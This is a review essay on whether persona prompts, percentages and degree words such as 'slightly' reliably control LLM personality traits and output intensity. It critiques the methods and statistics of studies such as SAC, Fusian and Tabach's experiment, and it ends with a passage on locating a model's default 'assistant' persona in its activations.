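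Even a persona with the right five scores may not answer as a person would. People who agree with one statement about extraversion tend to agree with the others, and answers about each of the other traits cluster in the same way. In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) found that two small models with persona prompts reproduced these clusters only weakly. When they instead trained a small set of added weights on the answers of thousands of people, the match roughly doubled. They conclude that average trait scores, which most research into personality prompts relies on, are a weak test of whether a model can stand in for a human respondent.

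### Sixteen traits and two baselines

*SAC* (Specific Attribute Control) takes its traits from the Sixteen Personality Factors (16PF), psychologist Raymond Cattell's scheme, which divides personality more finely than the Big Five does. The traits include warmth, dutifulness, distrust and reserve. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all much more capable than the open models in Cho and Cheong's study.

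The researchers first measured each model with no persona, using two tests. In one, the model rated 163 statements from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". The other consisted of behavioural questions. For each trait, the researchers chose three behaviours and asked how often, how deeply, how readily, how willingly and with how much effort the model does each one. One question was "How often do you cheer people up?", with answers from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time).

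The table gives the scores for six traits, with the result from the statements first and the result from the behavioural questions second:

| Trait | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 4.60 / 3.90 | 4.90 / 3.20 | 4.70 / 3.40 |
| Emotional stability | 4.60 / 3.70 | 4.70 / 3.30 | 5.00 / 4.20 |
| Introversion | 3.20 / 3.50 | 2.30 / 3.00 | 3.60 / 3.40 |
| Distrust | 2.50 / 4.00 | 1.50 / 3.80 | 2.00 / 3.00 |
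| Anxiety | 2.00 / 3.80 | 2.20 / 3.50 | 1.70 / 3.80 |
| Emotionality | 1.50 / 3.40 | 1.10 / 3.20 | 1.60 / 2.80 |

The statements describe the familiar default persona, which is warm, stable, trusting and calm. The researchers see this profile as a sign that the developers shaped it deliberately. The three models agree closely on warmth and emotional stability, less on distrust, and least on introversion.

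On the behavioural questions, that persona almost disappears. Claude scores as more distrustful than warm, and Gemini as more anxious than warm. All 16 of Claude's scores lie between 3.0 and 3.9, compared with a range of 1.1 to 4.9 on the statements. *SAC* treats scores near 3 as a natural, moderate level of each trait, but it seems more likely that the wording of the prompt explains them. The behavioural prompt names the trait, defines it, and asks for the number that "best represents the intensity". A model could take this as asking how strongly an anxious person feels anxiety, rather than how anxious the model itself is. *SAC* measures the effect of its method as a change from this second baseline, so the interpretation of all later results depends on what these scores mean.

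### Descriptions that lowered the trait

Before testing their own method, the researchers tried P², which puts a written description of a person high in a trait into the prompt. They wrote descriptions for all 16 traits and used the 163 statements to measure the effect. P² lowered the trait it was meant to raise for 11 of the 16 traits in Claude, 10 in Gemini and 3 in GPT-4o. A description of a very warm person lowered Claude's warmth score from 4.90 to 2.30.

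*SAC* concludes that a method designed for five broad traits doesn't carry over to sixteen narrow ones. But the same kind of descriptions were evidently clear enough for GPT-4o to follow, since with them it reached the maximum score of 5.00 on warmth, emotional stability, assertiveness, gregariousness and introversion.

Adding each change to its baseline gives the score Claude reached, and all 16 scores fall between 2.2 and 3.2, whether the description was of a warm person, a distrustful one or an orderly one. Traits that started high fell into this band and traits that started low rose into it. A ceiling effect can't be the cause, because a trait with no room to rise would stay where it was. Perhaps Claude chose the middle option for most statements, or gave the same answer whichever way a statement was worded, so that the reversed items cancelled out the rest. In either case, the descriptions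 would have changed how Claude handled the test, and the scores would be poor evidence of how warm or orderly a persona Claude would have written.

### A requested number and an answer on the same scale

The SAC prompt defines a trait, sets it to a level from 1 to 5, and lists adjectives for every level. For warmth, level 1 is "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring" and level 5 is "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". The lowest level is a weak form of the trait, so the scale has no setting for a cold persona. One of the behavioural questions, with its five numbered answers, follows the adjectives.

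*SAC* reports that in all three models and for all 16 traits, scores were well below the baseline at level 1, close to it at level 3 and well above it at level 5. The paper describes the change as smooth and fine-grained.

However, the prompt tells the model that warmth is at level 5, then asks for an answer from 1 to 5 that represents warmth at that intensity. The model can simply answer 5. It doesn't need to imagine a warm person or even to read the question about cheering people up. The table shows the average change from the baseline that each model would show if it did nothing except repeat the number:

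| Model | Average baseline | Change at level 1 | Change at level 3 | Change at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.80 | −2.80 | −0.80 | +1.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.41 | −2.41 | −0.41 | +1.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.40 | −2.40 | −0.40 | +1.60 |

The paper presents this same pattern of a large fall, a small change and a clear rise as evidence of control. Its bar charts don't give exact values, so a precise comparison isn't possible, but the axis marks, which go down to −3 for level 1 and up to 1.5 for level 5, are consistent with these figures.

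The low scores are also suspicious because they fit the number in the prompt better than the description beside it. Someone who is "occasionally empathetic" should answer some questions about frequency with "occasionally", which is a 3, or at least with "seldom", which is a 2. Scores two or three points below the baseline must be close to 1, or "never".

Big5-Scaler is less open to the shortcut of copying the number from the prompt, because a model can't answer a five-option question with "70". It would have to convert the number to the questionnaire's scale, and reverse it for statements where agreement indicates less of the trait. A capable model could still do this arithmetic for each statement.

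Even without the copying problem, the experiment couldn't show fine control, because the researchers defined five levels but requested only levels 1, 3 and 5. A model that can produce only low, middle and high settings would pass this test perfectly. It remains unknown whether level 2 produces anything different from level 1 or level 3, which is what matters to a developer who wants a slightly warmer tutor.

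The claim that SAC is a "stark improvement" over P² has a similar weakness. The researchers tested P² with the 163 statements and SAC with the behavioural questions, and these two tests gave very different scores even when the models had no persona. A fair comparison would use the same test for both. Testing SAC with the statements would have been especially useful, because the model answers them with letters and so couldn't repeat the number in its prompt.

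One set of results goes beyond copying. For each trait they adjusted, the researchers also measured the other 15, for which the prompt gave no number. Raising warmth lowered reserve and distrust, and raising emotional stability lowered anxiety, as psychologists would expect. The models evidently used the trait's meaning as well as its level, though the prompt encouraged this by mentioning that the adjustment "may affect other traits differently". For each adjusted trait, the researchers identified the two others that changed most, and they interpreted 13 of the 16 pairs. The three they left out include the pair for orderliness. In Claude, adjusting orderliness changed gregariousness and imagination most, which is much harder to explain.

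## Percentages of a personality type

The strongest evidence that a percentage in a prompt fails to set the degree of a trait comes from Chen and Pan's *Fusian* paper (March 2026). They added phrases such as "You are 70% Extraverted" to two kinds of persona prompt and tested both on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B. In three of the four combinations of prompt and model, the average error was within three points of the error a model would make if it ignored the prompt and always scored 50%.

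Chen and Pan conclude that prompting is "insufficient for precise continuous control", and the low correlations support this. They add that Qwen3-14B often defaulted to "a generic persona", but this is a guess at why the correlations are low, and some of the published figures are evidence against it.

The prompts were baselines for the paper's method, which mixes trained adapters. Baselines often get less tuning than the method they are compared with, and the paper doesn't print the full prompts, so better wording might have improved the results.

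### Turning fifty answers into a percentage

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Extroversion or Introversion?*, compiled the questionnaire from public MBTI tests. It has 50 questions for each of the four axes, and each question offers one option for each pole. In one question, option A is enjoying a wide social circle and option B is preferring to be left alone. The model answers with a number from 1 (strongly agree with A) to 5 (strongly agree with B), where 3 is neutral.

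Chen and Pan give a pole two points for strong agreement, one point for mild agreement and nothing for a neutral answer. The score is the requested pole's share of all the points:

Trait percentage = 100 × points for the requested pole / points for both poles

A model could score exactly 70% extraverted with these answers:

| Answer | Questions | Points for extraversion | Points for introversion |
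|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extraverted | 16 | 32 | 0 |
| Mildly extraverted | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Neutral | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly introverted | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Strongly introverted | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 42 | 18 |

Extraversion has 42 of the 60 points, or 70%.

This formula measures how consistently the answers favour one pole, not how strongly. A model that gave the mildly extraverted answer to all 50 questions would score 100%, the same as one that gave the strongly extraverted answer every time. An ordinary average, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, would give the mild answers a score of 75. A model that gave 49 neutral answers and one mildly extraverted answer would also score 100% under the formula. If all 50 answers were neutral, the score would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

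To score 70%, a model has to answer a fair number of questions as an introvert would. It can't learn this from the phrase "70% Extraverted", and a person given the same instruction might well choose mild answers throughout. Chen and colleagues' template also puts only one question in each prompt. If Chen and Pan kept that format, the model couldn't count the introverted answers it had already given.

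The formula could therefore give a sensible model a score of 100% for every request above 50% and 0% for every request below it. Those scores would have an MAE of 25, but their correlation with the requested percentages would be about 0.87. No prompt in the experiment came close to that correlation, so the formula can't be the whole explanation.

### Four combinations of model and prompt

The PersonaLLM prompt states the persona's traits outright, while P² describes a person who has the trait. The figures are averages over the eight poles:

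| Model | Prompt | MAE | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | PersonaLLM | 14.97 | 0.35 |
| gpt-5-mini | P² | 22.39 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | PersonaLLM | 24.46 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | P² | 23.28 | 0.08 |
| Any model that always scores 50% | – | 25 | undefined |

Only gpt-5-mini with the PersonaLLM prompt clearly beat the constant answer. P² may have done worse on that model because it describes someone who fully has the trait, which conflicts with a request for 30%. But the two prompts did about equally badly on Qwen3-14B.

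Chen and Pan write that gpt-5-mini understands the general direction of a trait but struggles to tell 60% from 80%. They don't report the scores for those two requests, so the second claim is an inference from the low correlation, though a reasonable one. If the scores follow a straight line with even scatter around it, a correlation of 0.35 means that a request for 80% gives a higher score than a request for 60% only about 57% of the time. At 0.68, the highest correlation any prompt reached on any pole, the figure is only about two-thirds.

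The claim about direction is more doubtful. A model that responded only to whether a request was above or below half would, like the two-setting switch, have an r of about 0.87. But earlier results make the claim plausible if "direction" means the pole named in the prompt. Chen and colleagues used the same questions and asked Llama2-chat-13B for each pole without giving a percentage. The model scored on the requested side for all eight poles, and the requested pole's share rose by about 22 percentage points on average. The questionnaire can apparently detect a change of persona, at least in that model.

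### Requests that worked in reverse

The results for individual poles are much less uniform than the averages. Each cell gives the MAE and then r:

| Pole | gpt-5-mini, PersonaLLM | gpt-5-mini, P² | Qwen3-14B, PersonaLLM | Qwen3-14B, P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 10.98 / 0.59 | 19.38 / 0.52 | 35.45 / −0.78 | 22.84 / 0.26 |
| Introversion | 17.49 / −0.57 | 19.42 / 0.55 | 23.35 / 0.33 | 22.19 / 0.51 |
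| Intuition | 15.38 / 0.67 | 27.17 / −0.61 | 20.97 / −0.38 | 15.85 / −0.53 |
| Sensing | 11.95 / 0.47 | 24.18 / −0.53 | 21.24 / 0.50 | 21.27 / −0.05 |
| Feeling | 13.18 / 0.45 | 34.53 / −0.30 | 24.88 / 0.17 | 17.35 / 0.34 |
| Thinking | 18.89 / 0.68 | 13.78 / 0.59 | 22.71 / 0.67 | 18.57 / 0.42 |
| Perceiving | 17.29 / 0.05 | 19.49 / −0.10 | 23.64 / 0.41 | 49.31 / −0.26 |
| Judging | 14.58 / 0.45 | 21.13 / 0.19 | 23.43 / 0.44 | 18.84 / −0.09 |

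Eleven of the 32 correlations are negative, which means that asking for more of a trait tended to produce less of it. For a developer, a prompt that does this on some traits is worse than one that does nothing. The average r of 0.04 for gpt-5-mini with P² is near zero because it combines correlations as high as 0.59 with others as low as −0.61, not because the prompt had no effect.

"30% extraverted" and "70% introverted" are the same request, so a model that took the percentages literally would have the same r for both poles. With the PersonaLLM prompt, gpt-5-mini had an r of 0.59 for extraversion and −0.57 for introversion. In both cases it tended to give more extraverted answers when the number was larger, as if only the number mattered. With the same prompt, Qwen3-14B tended to give more introverted answers when the number was larger, whichever pole the prompt named.

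Some of these reversals may be chance. Chen and Pan don't state how many requests each correlation is based on. If there were ten, any r between about −0.63 and 0.63 would be compatible with no relation, and only four of the 32 fall outside that range, including Qwen's −0.78 for extraversion.

Chen and Pan single out Intuition as a pole that most methods fail to control, and suggest that abstract thinking is subtler in language than thinking or feeling. As evidence from the prompts, they list three negative correlations: −0.61 for gpt-5-mini with P², and −0.53 and −0.38 for Qwen3-14B. They leave out the fourth correlation, 0.67 for gpt-5-mini with the PersonaLLM prompt, which is almost the highest any prompt reached. With that prompt, gpt-5-mini adjusts Intuition about as well as Thinking, so Intuition can't be too subtle for it to adjust. The wording of the P² prompt is a likelier cause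 of the failure, at least in that model.

### Errors too small for their correlations

Some of the errors and correlations can't both be right if the requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100. With P², Qwen3-14B had an MAE of 15.85 for Intuition even though its scores tended to fall as the request rose. Over the full range, the smallest possible MAE without a positive correlation is about 18. To get even that low, a model would have to match every request between 10% and 90% exactly and answer the rest with the opposite extreme, which is implausible. For gpt-5-mini, the introversion MAE of 17.49 with an r of −0.57 is impossible for the same reason.

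The two statistics probably come from different requests. Chen and Pan describe the MAE as an average over "sampled" targets and r as a correlation over evenly spaced ones. A small sample could have a low error by luck, and a sample from a narrow range could have one even if the model ignored the targets. When training their own method, Chen and Pan drew targets from what they call "the controllable range", and they may have done the same in the test. If the test targets ran only from 40 to 100, a model that always scored 70 would have an MAE of 15, about the same as the best prompt.

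Comparing the prompts with an MAE of 25 may therefore make them look more accurate than they are. The correlations are better evidence of poor control, because a narrower range of targets wouldn't by itself make a positive correlation negative.

### The error of 49.31 for Perceiving

In the MBTI, a Perceiving person is spontaneous and flexible, and a Judging person is organized and likes to plan. Qwen3-14B's MAE of 49.31 for Perceiving with P² is more than twice its error for any other pole with that prompt. If the requests covered the full range, a model that always scored about 1% or always scored about 99% would have almost exactly this error. Without Perceiving, Qwen's average error with P² would drop from 23.28 to 19.56, below gpt-5-mini's.

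The error is the same whether the model was stuck near 0% or near 100%, but the explanations are opposite. A score near 0% would mean that Qwen3-14B kept answering as an organized planner, which is probably its default persona. La Cava and Tagarelli (2024), in *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, gave 12 open models an MBTI test with no persona, and all of them leaned towards Judging when randomness was almost turned off. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Personality Meets Quantization*, found the same in six more, including Qwen2.5-14B, an earlier model of the same size. A score near 100% would mean that the description of a spontaneous person had worked too well and the percentage had no effect.

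Qwen's result for Judging makes the default persona a less likely explanation. If the model had answered as a planner whatever the prompt requested, it would also have scored close to 100% on every request for Judging, with another error of about 50, but its actual error was 18.84.

The pole's name may also have caused trouble. "Extraverted" means much the same in the MBTI as in everyday English, but "perceiving" ordinarily means noticing things. Jiang and colleagues designed P² for the Big Five, so MBTI poles such as this one needed new descriptions. A description based on the everyday meaning of "perceiving" would have had little to do with the questions.

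### The "generic persona"

Chen and Pan infer the generic persona from Qwen's high overall errors, which could have many causes. They don't report the model's score with no persona or its scores at each requested level.

A model that always answered as its default persona would have the same mean absolute error (MAE) for both poles of an axis. With the PersonaLLM prompt, Qwen3-14B comes close to this on two of the four axes, with errors of 23.64 for Perceiving and 23.43 for Judging, and 20.97 for Intuition and 21.24 for Sensing. But these errors are too low to fit a strong default, since a persona that was always 90% Judging would have an MAE of 41 on that axis if the requests covered the full range. If Qwen did return to a fixed persona, that persona had no clear leaning between planning and spontaneity, unlike the organized assistant that earlier studies found. Scores near the middle could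 equally come from answers that contradict each other from one question to the next.

Before *Fusian*, *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) reported that some models' writing kept showing certain levels of agreeableness and neuroticism even when prompts requested the opposite. It suggested that an "inherent default role" as a helpful assistant may be responsible.

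Better evidence comes from experiments that assigned complete MBTI types, without percentages, and also tested each model with no persona. La Cava and Tagarelli gave 12 models a detailed description of each of the 16 types and repeated every test 30 times. With randomness almost turned off, Mistral 7B came out as ESFJ whatever type the prompt assigned. It was also ESFJ with no persona, so this is default-persona collapse in the strict sense. SOLAR, another open model, matched the assigned type 79% of the time, which shows that collapse wasn't universal even among small models of that period.

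Vicuna, a third model in that study, also gave the same result for all 16 prompts. That result was ENFJ, but its type with no persona was ENTJ, so the persona prompts had changed its answers. Someone who saw only the prompted results would probably have concluded that Vicuna had returned to its default.

A default persona can also partly shift the persona a model is assigned. Fu and colleagues assigned each of the 16 types to Llama 3.1-8B, which is an ENFJ when given no persona. The model matched the assigned type in seven cases. In the other nine, every letter that changed moved towards ENFJ, whereas random errors would have gone in both directions. For example, a request for ISFJ gave INFJ, and a request for INFP gave ENFP. The shift was strongest on Sensing, which the model failed to show in six of eight cases, and absent on Thinking, which it showed every time.

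The two largest models in the same study, each with at least 70 billion parameters, came out as ENFJ for every prompt when run at full numerical precision. Fu and colleagues describe this as robustness, but it means that prompting failed completely as a way to assign a persona. The result is surprising because Chen and colleagues found that larger models generally followed personality prompts better. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, since Chen and colleagues explained each trait at length, whereas Fu and colleagues only told the model which type to adopt.

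None of these experiments used prompts that specified how strongly to express a personality. They make it plausible that a default persona interferes when a prompt specifies a percentage, but they don't show that this happened in Qwen3-14B.

### Data that would show a return to the default

Testing the explanation would take a score with no persona and repeated scores at several percentages, with requests phrased for both poles. The invented figures below show what different failures would look like. Every score is a percentage of extraversion, for a model that scores 65 with no persona:

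| Behaviour | 20% extraverted | 80% extraverted | 20% introverted | 80% introverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate control | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Return to the default persona | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Only the named pole has an effect | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the number has an effect | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Compressed range | 45 | 55 | 55 | 45 |

Running the same request several times would distinguish all of these from noise, which would make the score vary between runs. Looking at the individual answers would also help, because a score of 50% can come from strong answers that cancel out or from mostly neutral answers with a few mild ones.

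*Stable Personas* (2026) used most of this design, but with low, moderate and high levels of ADHD symptoms instead of percentages. It scored each level and a default condition across 50 runs. The persona condition accounted for about 92% of the variation in self-reported symptoms, and the choice of model for only 0.3%. Yet the moderate level scored close to the default in some cases. The default score averaged 14.7 across models, while Claude's moderate personas averaged 15.7 and those of GPT OSS, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 22.1. The cross-model average doesn't show whether Claude's moderate persona differed from Claude's own default.

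## Words of degree such as "slightly" and "drastically"

When a graded request produces the wrong score on a personality questionnaire, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the request, the persona or the questionnaire. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested degree words without a persona or questionnaire. In 6,620 runs, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had to turn a degree word into a single number. It gave weak and strong words different numbers but gave many words of similar strength the same one, and in some conditions the word did not affect the number.

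### Ten words and five answers

The task described an imaginary job split into three activities, whose shares of working time had to add up to 100%. The simplest prompt was a sentence like "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation", and the model answered by sending new shares to a software tool. Tabach ranked ten degree words in six tiers, then tried each word 30 times. From weakest to strongest, the tiers were slightly and marginally; somewhat and mildly; moderately; considerably and substantially; significantly; and drastically and dramatically.

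With randomness turned off, the ten words produced only five distinct medians:

| Words | Median share for innovation |
|---|---|
| moderately | 0.45 |
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 0.50 |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| drastically, dramatically | 0.70 |

Spearman's rho between tier and answer was still 0.845, although in at least eight of the 41 pairs of words from different tiers, the supposedly stronger word's median was no higher than the weaker word's. This again shows that a high rank correlation can hide a lot of confusion. Adding randomness raised the number of distinct medians to six and left rho almost unchanged, at 0.834.

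"Moderately" ranked below all four of the weaker words. Tabach suspects that it works as advice to keep things moderate rather than as a request for a medium-sized increase. Tabach also suggests that the repeated 0.50 could be a hedge, but no run omitted the degree word, so 0.50 could also be the model's answer to any request for more. This prompt didn't mention the current share either, and nobody can work out how much "slightly more" is without it.

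It is also unclear how well people would do, because no human participants have done the task. Tabach devised the ranking, drawing on a standard grammar of English that lists only three of the ten words. Many people would probably treat "slightly" and "marginally" as synonyms, but they would be less likely to place "moderately" below both.

Tabach also ran 20 control prompts that asked for exact shares, and the model reproduced the shares in all 20. The tool therefore worked and the model could handle numbers, so the loss must occur when the model turns a word into an amount.

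### When the prompt gives the starting value

In most runs, the prompt included the current share, which ranged from 0% to 89%. This helped when there was plenty of room for an increase. For starting shares of up to 10%, rho was above 0.91, and for starting shares of 0% or 5%, the strong words gave shares about 40 points higher than the weak ones.

As the starting share rose, the words lost their effect. From a start of 50%, the gap between weak and strong words was 5 points. From 75%, all ten words gave a median of 80%, so "slight" and "drastic" increases were both 5 points. The model could have gone higher, since from a start of 89% it sometimes chose about 91%.

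Tabach reports that the starting share accounts for 78% of the variation in the ranked answers and the word for 8%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the starting share, because the answers are final shares, which depend on where they began. If a model gave every word a fixed meaning, from 4 extra percentage points for the weakest to 40 for the strongest, Tabach's ten starting shares would still account for about 86% of the variation in its answers, ignoring the 100% limit. The identical answer from a starting share of 75% is better evidence that the starting share can override the word.

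When the starting share was 89%, the model sometimes left it unchanged. Every word up to "moderately" produced a small increase in all 30 runs. With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", the model never changed the share, and usually explained that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Dramatically" led to a change in only one of 30 runs, but "drastically" did so in 28, perhaps because it can mean "as much as possible", a request the model can always meet. The two words had given identical medians when the prompt didn't mention the starting share.

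### Degrees of anger, formality and conciseness

A persona prompt describes a manner of writing, which is much more complex than a share of working time. The 2024 experiments by Zhou and colleagues come closer to testing this. They had six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, answer questions at ten levels of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to produce the Elo ratings, in which a text with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons. For conciseness, the researchers counted words instead.

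They measured calibration error as the gap between a level's average rating and the rating it would have if all ten levels were evenly spaced. They measured consistency as the spread of ratings across different questions at the same level.

They didn't assume that a phrase such as "very angry" would produce the right amount of anger. For each model and quality they started with 20 phrases, which for anger ran from "serenely peaceful" to "utterly livid, maximum anger", and kept the ten that worked best on a separate set of questions. They then tried phrases chosen by testing the other models, and finally a fixed set of adverbs, from "extremely not" to "extremely", for every quality. The table gives GPT-4's calibration error, apparently in steps of the ten-level scale:

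| Quality | Phrases chosen for GPT-4 | Phrases chosen for other models | Fixed adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Happiness | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| Formality | 0.73 | 1.29 | 1.75 |
| Understandability | 0.69 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Conciseness | 0.79 | 1.63 | 7.17 |

The first column's advantage comes partly from selection, since nobody tuned the fixed adverbs, and "extremely not angry" is odd English. The second column is a fairer comparison because its phrases were also selected. Across the six models and five qualities, phrases chosen for other models gave a larger error than the model's own phrases in 26 of 30 cases. The best phrase for the fourth-lowest level of formality was "highly inappropriate" for GPT-4 and "neutral" for the largest Llama 2. Even the order of the best phrases sometimes differed between two models.

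Answers varied a lot even with the best phrases. At a given level of anger, GPT-4's ratings had a standard deviation of about one step. If the levels are evenly spaced and the ratings follow a bell curve, asking for one more level of anger would produce an angrier answer only about three-quarters of the time.

Numbers in a prompt can also compress the range. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B settings such as "formality: 2/7" and had an LLM judge rate the resulting texts from 1 to 7. Each extra step in the request raised the rating by 0.32 points on average, so moving from the lowest setting to the highest changed it by about two points instead of six. When they instead adjusted the probabilities of words as the model wrote, each step raised the rating by 0.61 points, so the judge could evidently detect larger differences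 than the prompts produced.

*TEMPER* (2026), which tests whether emotional wording disrupts mathematical reasoning, includes a small experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote maths problems with an emotion at an intensity of 1, 3 or 5 out of 5. In each model, the share of texts in which a classifier recognized the requested emotion rose steadily with the requested intensity for only three of the six emotions. For joy, the share fell as the requested intensity went up, from 39.7% to 34.4% for Llama and from 76.0% to 69.0% for DeepSeek. Recognition is an imperfect measure of intensity, because the classifier might label a wildly joyful text as surprise.

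### Wrong amounts and side effects

A model can also change something that the prompt never mentioned. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) separates such changes from errors in the requested quality. In the study, models rewrote existing texts to change their reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary or length. Formulas rather than a judge scored each quality from 0 to 1. The prompts used "slightly" for changes smaller than 0.2, "much" for changes larger than 0.5 and no degree word for changes in between.

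Chang and colleagues treat the requested change and the actual change as arrows from the original text. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested change. The side-effect score is the part of the actual change at right angles to the request, divided by the length of the actual change. Suppose a user wants formality to rise by 0.4 and nothing else to change, but the model raises formality and reading difficulty by 0.3 each. Miscalibration is then 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, and the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71.

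Larger models came closer to the requested amount. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Chang and colleagues had sorted both the targets and the results into the bands that their degree words stood for, so these errors reflect results that fell in the wrong band. Side effects hardly improved with size. Llama 3.3-70B had the lowest median side-effect score in its family, 0.718, about the same as in the example above. More detailed instructions reduced the 8B model's miscalibration to 0.444, but side effects remained severe.

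Some of these side effects may actually be errors of degree. Each prompt in the main test requested changes to three qualities at once, and the side-effect score also rises when a model changes the requested qualities in the wrong proportions. If a user asks for text that is much more formal (0.6) and slightly longer (0.15), and the model raises both by 0.4, the score is about 0.51 even though nothing else has changed.

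Prompts also had true side effects. When a prompt asked Llama 3.3-70B only for a harder text, the result also tended to be more formal. Total error was larger when the prompt asked for a text that was harder but less formal, or easier but more formal, than when it asked for difficulty and formality to rise or fall together (0.535 compared with 0.404). Difficult texts are often formal in ordinary writing, and the model seems to reproduce that association even when the user doesn't want it.

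### The missing-scale explanation

These results suggest that control is poor partly because degree words and numbers have no fixed behavioural scale for the model. A request to be 60% extraverted doesn't specify how many invitations to accept, how long to talk or how many exclamation marks to use, whereas a request to spend 60% of working time on innovation specifies the result completely. The model has to supply a rule that connects the number to behaviour, and it may not choose the user's rule or apply the same one next time. Chang and colleagues expect some miscalibration with their own prompts because a model may not share their sense of "slightly" and "much".

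The explanation fits Tabach's results, in which the model copied numbers perfectly but bunched the words of degree together. It also fits the finding that phrases tuned for one model work poorly on another, because each model would have learned its own scale in training.

If the scale is missing, defining it should help. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to convert eleven probability words into numbers, using a prompt that defined 0 as definitely won't happen, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as definitely will happen. The models' average answers put the words in the same order as people do and were mostly close to human values. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37, though people also disagree among themselves about that word. In preliminary tests, before the prompt defined the scale,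 some models occasionally read it backwards.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because probability words have another advantage besides defined endpoints. People often translate them into percentages, so models have probably seen many examples of such translations, while hardly anyone writes down what percentage of extraversion "somewhat outgoing" represents.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models could convert a number into a word and then, in a separate query, convert the word back into a number. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the original number by 15 points on average, worse than 13 of the other models, and the best model missed by 4.5. Tabach's results may therefore understate how dependable degree words are in stronger models.

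Training can also give a model a scale. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B by rewarding rewrites that came close to the requested difficulty or formality. On new texts, its average miscalibration fell from 0.99 to 0.29. A model that returned every text unchanged would score about 0.99, and before this training Llama returned the text unchanged 13% of the time.

However, a model can learn the scale and still fall short of the requested intensity. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, trained the same 8B Llama model to write with a requested pleasantness between −1 and 1. For each target, the untrained model wrote several candidate replies, and training favoured those whose measured pleasantness was closer to the target. This should have taught the model what each number meant, and requested and measured pleasantness did correlate at 0.94. But a request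 for the maximum of 1 produced a measured pleasantness of only about 0.19. Replacing the written number with a learned signal didn't help.

Kim and Khalid attribute the shallow slope to the candidate replies used in training. Even the most extreme reply in each set was, on average, only about 0.22 away from neutral, so there were no strongly emotional replies for training to favour. When they requested extreme targets more often and sampled more varied candidates, the slope of measured against requested pleasantness rose from 0.26 to 0.40, where 1 would be perfect. They changed several things at once and had no human readers check the results, but the shallow slope is hard to attribute to the lack of a scale.

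If a model lacks a scale for words of degree, a developer can measure what each phrase produces and choose phrases accordingly, as Zhou and colleagues did. But this won't reach the ends of the range if the model rarely writes anything extreme. Neither the lack of a scale nor the rarity of extreme text easily explains why a request would have the opposite of its intended effect.

### What carries over to personas

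Neighbouring words of degree probably have similar effects in personality prompts too. In the nine-level prompts for personality traits, levels 6, 7 and 8 also differ only in the adverb, and their scores overlap. Those prompts avoid "moderately", which seems wise given Tabach's results. Personality prompts also have side effects. Serapio-García and colleagues found that neuroticism fell as the requested conscientiousness rose.

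The effect of the starting value is a looser analogy. A model whose default persona is already very agreeable has little room to become more so, and different requests for high agreeableness might give the same result, as the ten words did from a start of 75%. But Tabach's prompts stated the starting value and asked for an increase, whereas most persona prompts ask for a level and don't mention the default. The experiment therefore shows that a starting value can outweigh a degree word, but not that the default persona does.

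The number of levels that could be distinguished in Tabach's test doesn't apply to questionnaires either, because Tabach's model gave one number per request, and averaging many questionnaire answers can separate levels that a single answer would merge. A reader who sees only one reply from a persona is closer to Tabach's situation.

The perfect result for exact numbers applies least to personas, because no tool accepts "60% extraverted" as a setting. A developer could instead describe what the persona does at each level, such as how often it starts a conversation or changes the subject to itself. *SAC* moves toward this by listing adjectives for each level, but its test couldn't show whether the adjectives helped.

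## Where the default persona sits inside the model

A second proposed cause of poor control is that post-training gives the model a default character, and a weak request may not move the model far from it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located this default persona inside three open models and moved the models towards and away from it. They did not test requests for a particular degree of a trait, and other experiments show that a two-sentence prompt can move some models far from the default.

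### Computing the direction

A language model represents each word or piece of a word it processes as a list of numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers can compare where the points lie when the model speaks as different characters.

Lu and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive, with five system prompts for each. Under every prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. That made 1,200 answers per role. An LLM judge sorted the answers by how fully the model had taken on the role, and the researchers discarded those in which it had not. The average activation over the remaining answers, measured halfway through the model's layers, is the role's vector. The researchers collected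 another 1,200 answers from the default persona, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The direction is then a subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average default activation − average vector of the fully adopted roles

A model's position on the axis at any moment is the component of its activations along this direction.

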